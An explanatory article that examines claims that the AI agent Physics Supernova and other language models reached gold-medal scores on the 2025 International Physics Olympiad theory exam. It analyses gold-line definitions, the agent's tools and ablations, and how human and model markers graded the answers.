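# Physics Supernova and the AI gold-medal claims at the 2025 International Physics Olympiad

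## The exam, and what a gold-medal score in theory means

Physics Supernova is an AI agent for solving physics problems. Its language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, plans the work, calls software tools and uses their results over many steps. In September 2025, a team led from Princeton University reported in *Physics Supernova* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) that the agent had scored 23.5 points out of 30 on the theory problems of that year's International Physics Olympiad (IPhO), the leading international physics contest for secondary-school students. The team ranked that score 14th among 406 contestants and above the gold medallists' median theory score.

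The agent's makers ran it on the published problems after the contest, which it had not entered, and arranged the marking themselves. They used only the theory exam, which carries 30 of the Olympiad's 50 marks. The Olympiad awards medals on all 50, so researchers have to define a "gold-medal score" in theory, and they have not all defined it the same way.

### The contest and its medals

Each country sends up to five students to the International Physics Olympiad, who must be no older than twenty and must not have started university. The statutes prescribe two five-hour exams, with at least one full day of rest between them. The theory exam has three problems worth 30 marks in total, and the experimental exam has one or two problems worth 20. Contestants may bring only drawing instruments and a simple calculator.

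France hosted the 55th International Physics Olympiad in July 2025. Contestants sat the experimental exam on 19 July and the theory exam on 21 July, both at the École polytechnique outside Paris, according to the Société Française de Physique's *Dossier de presse IPhO France 2025* (2026). The chairs of the organising committee, writing in Reflets de la Physique (2026), counted 407 contestants from 87 countries, one more than the 406 in the Physics Supernova paper. They listed 37 gold, 81 silver and 96 bronze medals. The highest total score was 43.2 out of 50, according to Chandler's *France hosts 55th International Physics Olympiad* (Physics Today, 2025).

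Under the statutes, gold should go to 8% of contestants, rounded up. That makes 33 golds for either head count, but 37 were awarded. The likely reason is that the organisers propose the minimum mark for each medal after a preliminary marking, before the leaders of the national teams argue about their students' papers. If marks then rise and the minimums stay the same, more students reach them. The other medals fit this explanation, since gold and silver together went to 29% of contestants instead of the prescribed 25%, and 53% won a medal instead of the prescribed 50%.

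### The three theory problems

Each theory problem is worth 10 points. The official marking scheme divides these finely among the steps of a solution, and Qiu and colleagues counted 205 separate scoring points across the exam.

"Hydrogen and galaxies" starts with the Bohr model of the hydrogen atom, which is familiar Olympiad material, and moves on to the rotation of galaxies and the distribution of mass in the Milky Way. It ends with the Tully–Fisher relation, an observed link between how fast a galaxy rotates and how bright it is, and with MOND, a proposed change to the laws of motion or gravity that would explain galactic rotation without dark matter. Much of the work depends on graphs. In one step the contestant reads an orbital speed *v* at a radius *r* off a plotted curve and calculates the mass of the galaxy's central bulge as *M* = *v*²*r*/*G*, where *G* is the gravitational constant.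 The marking scheme expects about 9 × 10⁸ solar masses and allows an error of 25% either way. In a later step the contestant reads three peaks off a spectrum and turns each frequency shift into a speed along the line of sight. That speed depends on the emitter's distance *R* from the galactic centre:

*v*ᵣ = *v*☉ (*R*☉/*R* − 1) sin ℓ

Here *v*☉ and *R*☉ are the Sun's orbital speed and its distance from the centre, and ℓ is the direction of observation, 30° in this problem.

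The bulge question has a flaw. Huang (2026), in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, pointed out that the printed curve falls so fast beyond its peak that a real galaxy would need negative mass to produce it. A contestant who reads the curve accurately, but close to the peak, gets a bulge mass outside the permitted range. The step is worth only 0.1 points.

"Cox's timepiece" is about a clock by the British clockmaker James Cox that is powered only by changes in atmospheric pressure. Two short introductory parts, worth 1.3 and 2.0 points, cover tubes standing in liquid, and the part on the clock itself is worth the remaining 6.7. Qiu and colleagues rated the clock part as new to physics Olympiads and heavy in computation. Contestants have to understand the diagrams but don't have to measure anything on them.

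"Champagne!" covers how bubbles form, grow and rise (4.3 points), the sound a bubble makes when it bursts (3.3), and the opening of the bottle (2.4). The first part requires a rough reading from a figure. In the champagne and galaxy problems combined, the parts that involve some measurement on a figure are worth 12.1 of the 30 points, though many of those points come from derivation alone.

The problems were not equally hard for the human contestants. To be in the top 10%, a contestant needed about 9.0 points on the galaxies problem, about 8.0 on the champagne problem and only about 5.0 on the clock problem. Under the Olympiad's regulations, problems should be set so that roughly half the students get more than half the marks, but only roughly a tenth did so on the clock problem. Several delegations told the organisers that the exams were too long, a complaint also made in earlier years.

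### Where a theory gold line comes from

The statutes set one minimum score for each medal, with no separate minimum for the theory or experimental exam. In 2025 the organisers gave special prizes to Tong Pengyu of China for the best theory paper and Ionut-Gabriel Stan of Romania for the best experimental paper, but these prizes do not establish what theory score would count as gold.

One substitute is the theory scores of the 37 students who won gold. Qiu and colleagues report a minimum of 19.4 and a median of 22.8 for this group. Researchers usually mean that minimum when they refer to a gold line in theory. Another substitute is the 37 highest theory scores among all contestants, regardless of how they did in the experiments. For these, the same paper reports a minimum of 20.8 and a median of 23.0.

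The minimum theory score is higher among the top 37 students in theory than among the 37 gold medallists because gold depends on the combined theory and experimental score. A student with a strong experimental score can therefore win gold with a weaker theory score. Ranking by theory alone selects the 37 highest theory scores, so no other group of 37 contestants can have a higher minimum. At least one student in the theory top 37 must have missed gold, because one of the 37 medals went to a student who scored 19.4 in theory, below that group's minimum.

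*HIPHO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 13 recent physics Olympiad exams, gives a third figure for the gold line on the same exam, 19.7. Its abstract refers to official medal thresholds, but its appendix explains that the IPhO threshold is the lowest theory score of any gold medallist. The 19.4 figure is defined the same way, so the two should agree.

Neither paper explains the 0.3-point difference, and the statutes don't settle it because they contain no theory line. Yu and colleagues left out drawing tasks worth 0.6 points when they tested models, which reduced the maximum to 29.4, but removing those points from the students' scores as well would have lowered the line, not raised it. Two versions of the results list or a copying error could explain the gap. If both teams meant the same final marks, at least one of the figures must be wrong.

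| Line | Definition | Points out of 30 | Is 20.2 "gold"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, gold medallists | lowest theory score among the 37 winners of gold | 19.4 | yes |
| Yu and colleagues | same definition | 19.7 | yes |
| Qiu and colleagues, theory ranking | 37th-best theory score of all contestants | 20.8 | no |

Yu and colleagues reported the score of 20.2 in the last column for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, and counted it as gold. If the Olympiad had awarded 37 golds for theory alone, 20.2 would have missed by 0.6 points. It is also 2.6 points below the median gold medallist.

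For a system that sat only the theory exam, 20.8 is the fairer comparison because it compares everyone on the same 30 points and keeps the number of golds unchanged. The lower thresholds rest on the score of a single student, the gold medallist with the weakest theory paper, who must have earned the medal with good experimental work. A model that scores 19.4 has matched that student on theory, their weaker part, but has done none of the experimental work that made up for it.

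### How well 23.5 fits "elite gold medalists"

Physics Supernova's score of 23.5 is still 2.7 points above the strictest of the three gold-medal lines. The paper's title makes the stronger claim that the agent "matches elite gold medalists".

The agent's score is 0.7 above the median of the actual gold medallists and 0.5 above the median of the theory top 37. That puts it in the upper half of a very strong group, but thirteen contestants scored higher. The best human theory score, which Yu and colleagues give as 29.2, is 5.7 points above the agent's 23.5. The agent is above each of the gold lines by less than that. At one point the body of the paper uses the phrase "medium gold-level performance", which fits the scores better than the title does.

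The rank of 14th is also less certain than it sounds. It is based on an average over five runs, while each student had one attempt. The standard deviation was 0.8 points, and contestants' scores are close together in this range. Yu and colleagues counted 21 gold medallists with more than 22.7 points in theory. If only 13 contestants scored above Physics Supernova's average of 23.5, then at least eight gold medallists scored between 22.7 and 23.5, and a run one standard deviation below the average would rank 22nd at best.

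Qiu and colleagues add that the agent reached the top 10% on each problem separately. On the galaxies problem it roughly tied the human mark, scoring 9.02 against about 9.0. It led by 0.4 points on the champagne problem and by about 1.1 on the clock problem, where most students did badly.

Chandler reports that Brian Zhang, a gold medallist on the US team, noticed an error in the first question of the theory exam and left the question unanswered, and that the organisers gave him full credit. One student's marks will hardly change the median, but the contestants' official scores came out of a negotiation in which the agent had no part.

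### The missing experimental exam

The most obvious objection to the gold-medal claims is that they leave out the experimental exam, which carries two fifths of the marks. In 2025 this exam had two parts of equal weight. In one, students built a Gouy balance, which measures the apparent change in an object's mass in a magnetic field. They used it to characterise a magnet, then used the magnet to measure the horizontal component of the Earth's field. In the other, they dropped steel balls into sand, looked for the relation between a ball's energy and the width of its crater, and worked out whether the sand slows a sinking ball through solid friction or fluid drag. The organisers stressed measurement and uncertainty throughout.

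Success in theory does not guarantee success in the experimental exam. Tong had the best theory score, 29.2, but came second overall. The winning total was 43.2, so Tong scored at most 14.0 of the 20 experimental marks. Stan, who had the best experimental score, finished eighth. A student who scored 23.5 in theory would still have depended on the experimental exam for a medal, and would have finished with 23.5 out of 50 if they had scored nothing on it.

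Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and attribute it partly to limited access to the instruments. That is reasonable, because the organisers had a contractor design identical, self-powered kits for more than 400 students, and nobody could have replaced them with ordinary laboratory equipment without changing the test. Qiu's team also write that AI systems cannot yet handle instruments well enough, and hope that progress in robotics will change this.

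Qiu and colleagues suggest that simulated experiments could replace real ones. In a program-based exam, the contestant decides what to measure, runs the measurement in software and analyses the data. Some Olympiads used such exams during the pandemic, including the Asian Physics Olympiad in 2021 and the European one in 2020 and 2021. One European problem asked students to locate an unknown charge by firing simulated electron beams at it, which no Olympiad could safely or cheaply offer as a bench experiment. Qiu and colleagues argue that such exams test physics rather than dexterity and can pose harder experimental questions.

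This is a good argument for a different test, which would assess planning and data analysis separately from manual skill. It doesn't strengthen the 2025 score, because the team reported no result on a program-based exam, although past ones existed. A simulation also wouldn't replace everything involved in working with the sand and the magnet. The paper acknowledges this and calls tests with real instruments ultimately essential, because they are closer to actual research and because real equipment sometimes fails in the middle of an experiment.

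## How Physics Supernova works and what its tools add

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model on which Physics Supernova runs, scored 21.4 points on the 2025 theory problems without tools. That is above all three gold lines and would rank 30th among the contestants. With its tools, the agent scored 2.1 points more, which would rank 14th.

### The team and the code

Nine researchers wrote the Physics Supernova paper, six of them at Princeton and the others at Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, the University of Michigan and King's College London. The two lead authors are Jiahao Qiu of Princeton's AI Lab and Jingzhe Shi of Tsinghua. Shi won a gold medal at the 2021 Olympiad, finishing tenth, and was a marker in 2022.

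Qiu and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 1 September 2025, six weeks after the theory exam. The 2025 site of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, lists the paper without naming a track or workshop, so it is unclear what kind of peer review it had. They also published their code on GitHub, with a script for repeating the Olympiad runs.

### One run, step by step

The agent uses smolagents, an open-source library from the company Hugging Face. Gemini 2.5 Pro acts as the manager and works in rounds:

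1. The manager takes in the problem, with its sub-questions and figures, and whatever it has worked out so far.
2. It writes a passage of reasoning about what it needs next and which tool would help.
3. It writes code that calls the tool.
4. The tool returns a result, which the manager uses in the next round.

The rounds continue until the manager has an answer to every sub-question. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced this alternation of reasoning and tool calls in 2023 under the name ReAct. On the galaxies problem, for instance, the manager needs three frequencies from a printed spectrum. It can use the image tool to read them, then convert them into speeds in a later round.

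The manager chooses the order of the steps, so it may call the reviewer twice on one sub-question and skip it on the next. Qiu and colleagues contrast this with hard-coded workflows in AI for mathematics, such as the one Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Physics Supernova takes its design principle, "minimum pre-definition and maximal autonomy", from Alita, an earlier general-purpose agent by several of the same researchers.

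Little of this is specific to physics. Huang says the same of the ReAct framework and considers it an advantage, because the agent's design should carry over to other kinds of problem.

### The three tools

In the Olympiad runs, the agent and every tool that needed a language model used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so any gain had to come from dividing up the work, not from consulting a stronger model.

The ImageAnalyzer takes a high-resolution image and a question from the manager, makes the measurement and returns it as text. Without this tool, the manager has to read the figures itself while also keeping track of the problem and its own solution.

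The AnswerReviewer receives the manager's solution and notes, along with the original problem and its figures, and returns a critique. The team prompts the model to act as an "uncompromising Physics peer-reviewer" and check dimensions, signs, missing steps and arithmetic, with more attention to wrong results than to presentation. The team also instructs it to remind the manager to use the ImageAnalyzer for every measurement.

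In the prompt, the team first allows that the solution may be wrong, but then states as fact that "The worker's answer contains some error" and that the reviewer must point it out. This is false when the solution is right. The team doesn't explain the wording, but it probably keeps the reviewer from approving everything. It could also lead the reviewer to object to correct work and the manager to then spoil a good answer. Qiu and colleagues don't report how often either happened.

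The team compares the tool to a physicist's habit of asking whether a result makes physical sense. Their example is the ultraviolet catastrophe, the classical prediction that a hot body radiates without limit at short wavelengths, whose absurdity prompted Max Planck to rethink the theory. The checks in the prompt are closer to proofreading, and they are done entirely in ordinary language. Mathematicians can use a program such as Lean to check a proof mechanically, but the team notes that physics has no comparably reliable way to check whether the equations correctly represent the situation described.

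The team wrote the third tool, a small one that summarises progress, because the smolagents library has no built-in way to condense a long working history. In the released code, the manager calls this tool to summarise and finalise its work on long problems.

### Results over five runs

The team tested the full agent, the base model alone and two ablations of the agent, running each five times on every problem. An ablation removes one part of a system to see how far the score falls. The table gives average scores with standard deviations.

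| Set-up | Galaxies (10) | Clock (10) | Champagne (10) | Total (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 8.46 ± 0.16 | 5.30 ± 0.99 | 7.66 ± 0.51 | 21.4 ± 1.1 |
| Agent without AnswerReviewer | 8.62 ± 0.16 | 5.54 ± 0.61 | 8.26 ± 0.15 | 22.4 ± 0.6 |
| Agent without ImageAnalyzer | 8.58 ± 0.19 | 5.98 ± 0.54 | 8.26 ± 0.24 | 22.8 ± 0.6 |
| Full agent | 9.02 ± 0.11 | 6.08 ± 0.77 | 8.40 ± 0.27 | 23.5 ± 0.8 |

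The tools made a gold-level score more dependable. The base model's average is only 0.6 points above the strictest gold line of 20.8, so a run one standard deviation below that average would miss gold. A run one standard deviation below the full agent's average would score 22.7, which is 1.9 points above the line.

Five runs are few, so some of the differences in the table could be chance. One way to judge is to divide a difference by its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary if the team repeated the whole experiment. For two averages of five runs each, with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the standard error is

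√[(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / 5]

The standard error of the difference between the full agent and the base model is √[(0.8² + 1.1²) / 5] ≈ 0.61 points. The gain of 2.1 points is about 3.4 times as large. With samples this small, the usual threshold for ruling out chance is about 2.3 standard errors, so the overall gain is very probably real.

The evidence for the individual tools is weaker. Removing the AnswerReviewer lowered the score by 1.1 points, and removing the ImageAnalyzer lowered it by 0.7. The standard error of each difference is √[(0.8² + 0.6²) / 5] ≈ 0.45. The AnswerReviewer's contribution is about 2.4 standard errors, just above the threshold, and the ImageAnalyzer's is about 1.6, below it.

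These calculations account only for random variation between runs. All the runs used the same three problems, and an exam with fewer graphs or easier algebra might have required more or less use of the tools.

### Where the gains came from

The ImageAnalyzer's effect on the total score looks small partly because the agent's scores varied far more on the clock problem, which requires no measurement, than on either of the others. This variation hides small effects on the other problems. The tool clearly helped on the galaxies problem, which demands the most accurate reading of figures. Removing it lowered the score there by 0.44 points, about 4.5 standard errors. On the other two problems its effect was 0.10 and 0.14 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

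Removing the reviewer lowered the agent's score on the galaxies problem by 0.40 points, almost as much as removing the ImageAnalyzer did. The tools seem to have helped mainly when used together. With both, the agent beat the base model's 8.46 by 0.56 points, but with only one it scored 8.58 or 8.62. This may be because the reviewer reminds the manager to measure with the ImageAnalyzer, and without that reminder the manager may read the graphs itself.

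The ablations didn't include an agent with neither tool, so they don't show how much the loop, the summariser or the ability to write code contributes without the tools.

Qiu and colleagues conclude from the scores that the agent's advantage over the base model grows with the difficulty of the problem. The gains do rise with difficulty, from 0.56 points on the galaxies problem to 0.74 on champagne and 0.78 on the clock. But the clock gain is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance, while the galaxies gain is more than 6 standard errors. The base model also lost more marks on the harder problems, which left the agent more room to improve. The agent recovered 36% of the lost marks on the galaxies problem but only 17% on the clock.

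### Reading the spectrum

The team looked more closely at the three spectrum peaks in the galaxies problem. The correct values are 0.03, 0.15 and 0.26 MHz. In five attempts without the image tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro put the first peak at 0.05 three times and at 0.04 twice. It put the second at 0.16 and the third at 0.28 every time.

All fifteen readings were too high, and most were identical across attempts, so averaging more runs would not have removed the error. With the ImageAnalyzer, four of the five attempts came within 0.01 MHz on every peak. The fifth gave 0.045, 0.160 and 0.275 MHz, little better than the base model. Qiu and colleagues report that the average error fell from 0.015 to 0.004 MHz, though the error calculated from their printed readings is closer to 0.005 MHz. More than half of the remaining error comes from the fifth attempt.

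These small distances on the page make a large difference to the calculated speed of the gas. The spectrum shows a radio line of hydrogen at about 1,420 MHz, and the speed is *c*Δ*f*/*f*₀, where *c* is the speed of light, Δ*f* the shift and *f*₀ the line's normal frequency. A shift of 0.03 MHz corresponds to about 6 km/s. Misreading it as 0.05 MHz gives nearly 11 km/s. The agent averaged 2.46 out of 3.0 on this part of the problem, compared with 2.06 for the base model. That 0.40-point difference accounts for most of its 0.56-point lead on the whole problem.

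Even a perfect reading of the graph would have led to a contradiction. Huang found that the printed peaks lie above the line's normal frequency, which means that the gas is approaching the Sun. But the problem's diagram places the gas closer to the galactic centre than the Sun is, and the official formula implies that gas there is moving away. Huang corrected the axis before testing another agent on the problem. Qiu's team had used the original version.

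### Where the tools did not help

On two parts of the exam, the full agent did slightly worse than the base model. One was the galaxy-rotation part of Problem 1 (Part B), where the average fell from 2.28 to 2.20 out of 2.5. The team had classed this part as needing accurate measurement, so the ImageAnalyzer should have helped. The agent scored 2.20 in all five runs, and the base model's average is consistent with four runs at 2.3 and one at 2.2. If those were its scores, the difference comes from a single step worth 0.1 points.

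An accurate reading can lose the mark on the flawed bulge-mass step, so a better measuring tool could have hurt the agent here. The team published no step-by-step marks that would confirm this. Even if it did happen, the flaw would explain only 0.1 of the 0.3 points that the agent lost on this part in every run.

The other was the opening of the champagne bottle (Problem 3, Part C). The agent averaged 1.12 out of 2.4 and the base model 1.22, a difference that could be due to chance. Both lost about half the marks, although the team rated this part as only moderately hard to compute and it requires no measurement. The reviewer may have missed the mistakes because it runs on the same model that made them.

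The agent lost the most points on the last part of Problem 2, which covers the clock itself. It scored only 3.62 out of 6.7 there, though that was 0.58 points more than the base model. The 3.08 points it lost there are nearly half of the 6.5 it lost in total.

### The WolframAlpha test

Qiu and colleagues also tested a fourth tool, WolframAlpha, in a separate experiment that did not count toward the score of 23.5. WolframAlpha is a commercial service that answers scientific questions using calculation and stored data. The team wrote ten questions that require specialist reference data and compared the agent's answers with and without the tool.

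Without WolframAlpha, three of the agent's ten answers were accurate to three significant digits and two were accurate to four. With it, the counts rose to nine and six. The team counted an answer as accurate if it was off by no more than one in the last digit considered. One question asked for the specific enthalpy, or heat content per kilogram, of water at 650 K and 150 times atmospheric pressure. The agent gave 3,046.2 kJ/kg without the tool and 2,869.0 with it, against a reference answer of 2,868.6. With the tool, the only answer not accurate to three digits was to a question about how quickly aluminium slows electrons, and the agent had given the same wrong answer without it.

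The team chose questions that are easiest to answer by looking something up, so a large gain from a lookup tool is unsurprising. The result has little bearing on the Olympiad, which supplies the constants and reference formulas that contestants need. However, the general example command in the code released by Qiu and colleagues switches WolframAlpha on, so anyone who repeats the work by copying that command unchanged will run a different set of tools from the one that produced the Olympiad score.

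### Running time and cost

Qiu and colleagues do not report how long a run took, what it cost, or how many tool calls it made. This makes it hard to compare the agent with its own base model or with the students, who had five hours for the exam. The full agent almost certainly used more computing than the base model, because each review sends the solution and the original problem, including figures, through Gemini 2.5 Pro again.

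The base model might achieve some of the 2.1-point gain if it used as much computing as the agent, for example by generating several solutions and choosing the best. The team mentions this method as common in earlier work on physics problems but did not test it against the agent. Their comparison supports the claim that the agent beats a single attempt by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it does not show whether the tools are a better use of the extra computing than repeated attempts.

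## How the exam was given to the models and how the answers were marked

Qiu and colleagues used human markers for Physics Supernova, while a language model marked the answers behind most of the rival scores on the same exam. All the teams used the official marking scheme but applied it differently, and they also prepared the exam differently before giving it to the models. Each of these choices can move a score by several tenths of a point, and the agent leads the median gold medallist by only 0.7 points.

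### Preparing the exam

The contestants worked on paper, but someone has to convert the organisers' PDFs into text and image files for a language model. The three problems average about five pages and five figures each, and Huang warns that automatic text recognition often makes mistakes.

Huang therefore extracted the text by hand and saved it as Markdown, a plain-text format that Qiu's team had also used. Gemini represents each image with a fixed number of tokens, the units in which a language model processes its input. At the resolution Huang chose, this was about 2,240. Huang cropped the figures closely so that fewer tokens went to empty background, and split two-panel figures in half, which doubled the tokens available for the same content. Where a question told contestants to complete a table on the answer sheet, Huang added the table to the question. Huang didn't test any of these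 steps separately but expects that omitting one would lower the score slightly at most.

For HIPHO, their benchmark of physics Olympiad exams, Yu and colleagues used text recognition and had experts check every question and answer. They also added the required units to questions and split compound questions into numbered parts, so that models would leave less out. Splitting could help with one 1.8-point question in the galaxies problem, which asks in a single passage for two constants, two limiting cases, a formula for the enclosed mass and an estimate of a galaxy's mass. Numbering the parts doesn't make the physics easier, but the human contestants had to pick them out themselves.

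The team left out the 0.6 points for drawing because most models can't produce diagrams and the results are hard to judge. The paper doesn't identify the task, but 0.6 is the full value of the question that asks students to mark three gas clouds on a map of the Milky Way. The contestants' scores still include drawing, so leaving it out puts the models at a slight disadvantage.

### How the marking scheme works

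From the scheme's scoring points, Qiu and colleagues calculate the score for part *i* of a problem as

*S*ᵢ = Σⱼ *S*ᵢⱼ × 1[*P*ᵢⱼ is addressed]

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the *j*th scoring point in the part and *S*ᵢⱼ is its value. The last term equals 1 if the solution addresses that point and 0 if it doesn't. The scores for the parts add up to the score for the problem.

One of the examples in the paper's appendix is question C.1 of the galaxies problem, which is worth 0.5 points. The full solution and scheme are in IPhO's *Hydrogen and galaxies* (2025). The question gives the gravitational potential of a galaxy as

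φ(*r*, *z*) = φ₀ ln(*r*/*r*₀) exp[−(*z*/*z*₀)²]

where *r* is the distance from the galaxy's axis, *z* is the height above its plane, and φ₀, *r*₀ and *z*₀ are constants. Contestants have to show that a mass slightly above or below the plane oscillates around it, and find the angular frequency ω₀ of the oscillation. Each of these steps earns 0.1 points:

1. Use Newton's second law or an equivalent method.
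2. Project it onto the vertical axis.
3. Write the equation of motion, *z̈* = (2φ₀/*z*₀²) ln(*r*/*r*₀) *z* exp[−(*z*/*z*₀)²].
4. Simplify it near the plane, where the exponential is about 1.
5. Find the frequency, ω₀ = √[(2φ₀/*z*₀²) |ln(*r*/*r*₀)|].

The logarithm is negative when *r* is less than *r*₀, so the force pulls the mass back towards the plane. A student who gets everything right except the final expression still earns 0.4 points.

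The marker has to decide what counts as addressing a point. A solution that starts from the correct equation of motion has implicitly used Newton's second law, but a strict marker could still withhold the first 0.1. Tolerances vary from the nearest power of ten for some estimates to 0.01 km/s for the gas speeds calculated from the spectrum. The organisers explain that the spectrum's peaks lie exactly on grid points, so the only allowance needed is for rounding the speed of light.

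### Who marked Physics Supernova

Qiu and colleagues write that "human experts", including past Olympiad medallists, marked the solutions in detail. The official marking schemes came from ipho.olimpicos.net, an unofficial site. Huang used the same site because the organisers' website still had no solutions or marking schemes in February 2026.

Qiu and colleagues don't state how many markers they used or whether any of the markers were also authors, though one member of the team, Shi, had been an Olympiad marker. They also don't say whether the markers knew which version of the system had produced each solution, or whether two people marked the same work and agreed.

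These details matter because the marking involved about 4,100 decisions. The four set-ups were each run five times, producing the equivalent of 20 complete exams with 205 scoring points each. Markers who knew which solutions came from the full agent could have favoured them without meaning to, which would exaggerate the benefit of the tools. The reported standard deviation of 0.8 points wouldn't reveal consistently generous marking, because the scores of all five runs would rise. Crediting seven extra steps worth 0.1 points each would be enough to account for the agent's lead over the median gold medallist.

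The scores on Part C of the galaxies problem suggest that the markers were lenient. In this part, drawing on the map is worth 0.5 points, and the three readings and three speeds from the spectrum are worth 0.4 together. In a separate test of the image tool, Qiu's team counted a reading as accurate if it was within 0.01 MHz, which is about 200 times looser than the official tolerance on the speeds. No attempt in that test met the official standard for all three peaks. If the readings in the scored runs were similar, a marker who followed the scheme literally and gave nothing for drawing would have deducted 0.9 points. The agent lost only 0.54 on average, so the markers probably relaxed at least one of these rules.

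The contestants had team leaders to argue for more points. Chandler reports that Brian Zhang received full credit for an unanswered question, which shows how far the organisers could depart from the marking scheme. Physics Supernova had no such advocate and may have lost marks as a result. But it may also have gained marks because its answers weren't graded by the organisers' markers, who had no stake in its success. Nobody has measured either effect.

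### Automatic marking in HIPHO

Yu and colleagues tested 30 models on 13 exams, running each problem eight times. With 519 sub-questions, that comes to almost 125,000 answers, far too many for a small team to mark by hand, so they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade them.

The system marks each solution in two ways. First, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the official one. If they don't match, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides whether they are equivalent, since the same formula can take several forms. Separately, it checks the solution against each step in the official scheme and returns a number of points, with no explanation. The score is the higher of the two results:

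score = max(answer score, step score)

A solution with the right final answer therefore gets full marks even if the reasoning is wrong. Yu and colleagues argue that this follows human practice, in which a correct answer earns full credit and an incorrect one can still earn marks for its steps.

Olympiad practice varies more than that. The IPhO's 2022 marking rules give no marks for a correct formula without a derivation, unless it is simple enough to work out in one's head. The *Solution / marking scheme* (2023) for a problem on soil colloids is closer to HIPHO's rule. It awards 0.4 points for the formula *v*₀ = *I*₀/*M*, with partial credit of 0.2 for the equation behind it, *Mv*₀ = *I*₀. The 2025 scheme gives most of its points for steps, as in the example above, where the final expression earns a fifth of the marks.

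Huang argues that HIPHO's rule inflates scores whenever a model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. Huang cites earlier research in which language models often did this in mathematics, and other work in which even the best models couldn't accurately mark difficult intermediate reasoning when given the official marking scheme. Huang accepts that automatic scores rise and fall with human ones, but thinks accurate results require human markers.

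Yu and colleagues make a stronger case for marking the steps than for taking the higher score. Most earlier physics benchmarks marked only the final answer, so one slip at the end left a model with no credit. Others used steps written by a model, whereas HIPHO uses the organisers' steps. Yu and colleagues kept this approach when they presented the benchmark in 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

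### HIPHO's comparison with a human marker

Yu and colleagues checked their model grader by comparing its marks with a human expert's on two sets of solutions to the 2024 Olympiad, one by Gemini 2.5 Pro and one by Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The table gives the marks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its last column is calculated from the team's figures by applying HIPHO's rule to each part.

| Part of the 2024 exam | Human expert | Model grader, steps | Model grader, final answers | Higher of the two |
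|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 1B | 4.4 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2A | 5.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 2B | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 3A | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 3B | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Total | 24.8 | 24.6 | 18.8 | 25.1 |

The human total of 24.8 and the step total of 24.6 are almost the same, but only because large errors cancelled out. The model grader gave 1.6 points too many on Part 1B and 1.0 too few on Part 3B. Its marks for individual parts differed from the human's by 0.6 points on average. Claude 4 Sonnet's totals were also close, at 18.7 from the human and 18.3 from the model grader, but the marks differed by 0.8 points on each of two parts.

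The comparison supports marking the steps, because marking only the final answers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.0 points too few and Claude 4 Sonnet 6.4 too few. It also supports the choice of grader. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that earlier benchmarks had used, marked the steps, it gave the two models 5.9 and 4.4 points too few, respectively.

HIPHO reports the higher of two automatic scores, but the team compared the human marks with each score separately. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, taking the higher score on each part gives a total of at least 25.1, which changes the result from 0.2 points below the human total to at least 0.3 above it. Huang describes the rule as applying to each sub-question, which could raise the total further but not lower it. The rule corrected an error on Part 2A, where the steps had earned too little, but it could not correct the excess on Part 1B. In general, taking the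 higher of two imperfect marks keeps errors in the model's favour and removes some of those against it.

One human expert and one set of solutions per model are too few to estimate the size of this bias on the 2025 exam, but they show that a difference of a few tenths between an automatic score and a gold line means little. Averaging eight runs, as HIPHO does, reduces random marking errors but doesn't correct marking that is consistently too generous to a particular kind of solution.

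### Errors in the exam and its marking scheme

Huang used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a later Google model, to look for mistakes in the 2025 problems and official solutions, then checked its findings and confirmed three mistakes. Huang corrected them, and the same model then took the corrected exam as part of Huang's agent.

The first is the flaw in the rotation curve on the galaxies problem. Since the problem assumes almost no mass outside the galaxy's central bulge, orbital speed there should fall as 1/√*r*. The official solution takes a speed of 20 km/s at 10 kiloparsecs from the curve, so the curve should pass through about 28 km/s at 5 kiloparsecs, but the printed curve is higher there. A contestant who reads the curve accurately near the peak can lose the 0.1 points for the bulge mass and, if the marker is strict, another 0.1 for "the right value" of the speed. Huang instead accepted any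 point beyond the peak and compared the answer with an exact calculation for that point.

The wrong sign on the frequency axis of the spectrum could lose a contestant far more points. A contestant who took the axis literally would have the gas approaching the Sun and would place the three clouds at about 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0 times the Sun's distance from the galactic centre, instead of the official 0.95, 0.78 and 0.67. Under a literal reading of the marking scheme, this contestant could lose 0.1 points for the Doppler formula, 0.2 for the speeds, 0.1 for the distances and 0.4 for the map, or 0.8 in total. Physics Supernova lost less than that on the whole of Part C, so either it used the official sign or its markers accepted the alternative.

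The third error is in the official solution to the champagne problem, in a formula for the thickness *h* of a bubble's liquid film. The correct result is

*h* = 3σ²*t*² / (2*a*⁴ρ²*g*)

where σ is the surface tension, *t* the time the bubble takes to burst, *a* its radius, ρ the density of the liquid and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The official solution has √[σ³/(ρ³*g*)] where it should have σ²/(ρ²*g*). The units show that this is wrong, because the official expression gives a pure number instead of a length. The numerical answer is still right, since the organisers calculated it from a correct earlier formula. A human expert would probably notice the problem, but a model grader that checks each step against the printed scheme could reject a correct derivation.

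Huang found no public mention of these errors, including in earlier tests of AI on the exam. Qiu's team and Yu's team don't report correcting them. The contestant in Chandler's article may have noticed one during the exam, but the article doesn't identify the mistake.

### Huang's own marking

Huang also used human marking and is more open about it than Qiu's team. The project's public repository contains all the agent's solutions, and the paper explains where the marking departs from the official scheme. Most of these departures favour the agent.

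The agent produces only text, but three questions require a drawing. Huang told it to describe each drawing precisely and gave full marks if a reader could reconstruct the figure without ambiguity. This is a reasonable test of the physics, but it doesn't test accurate drawing by hand, which is worth 0.5 points in the map question alone.

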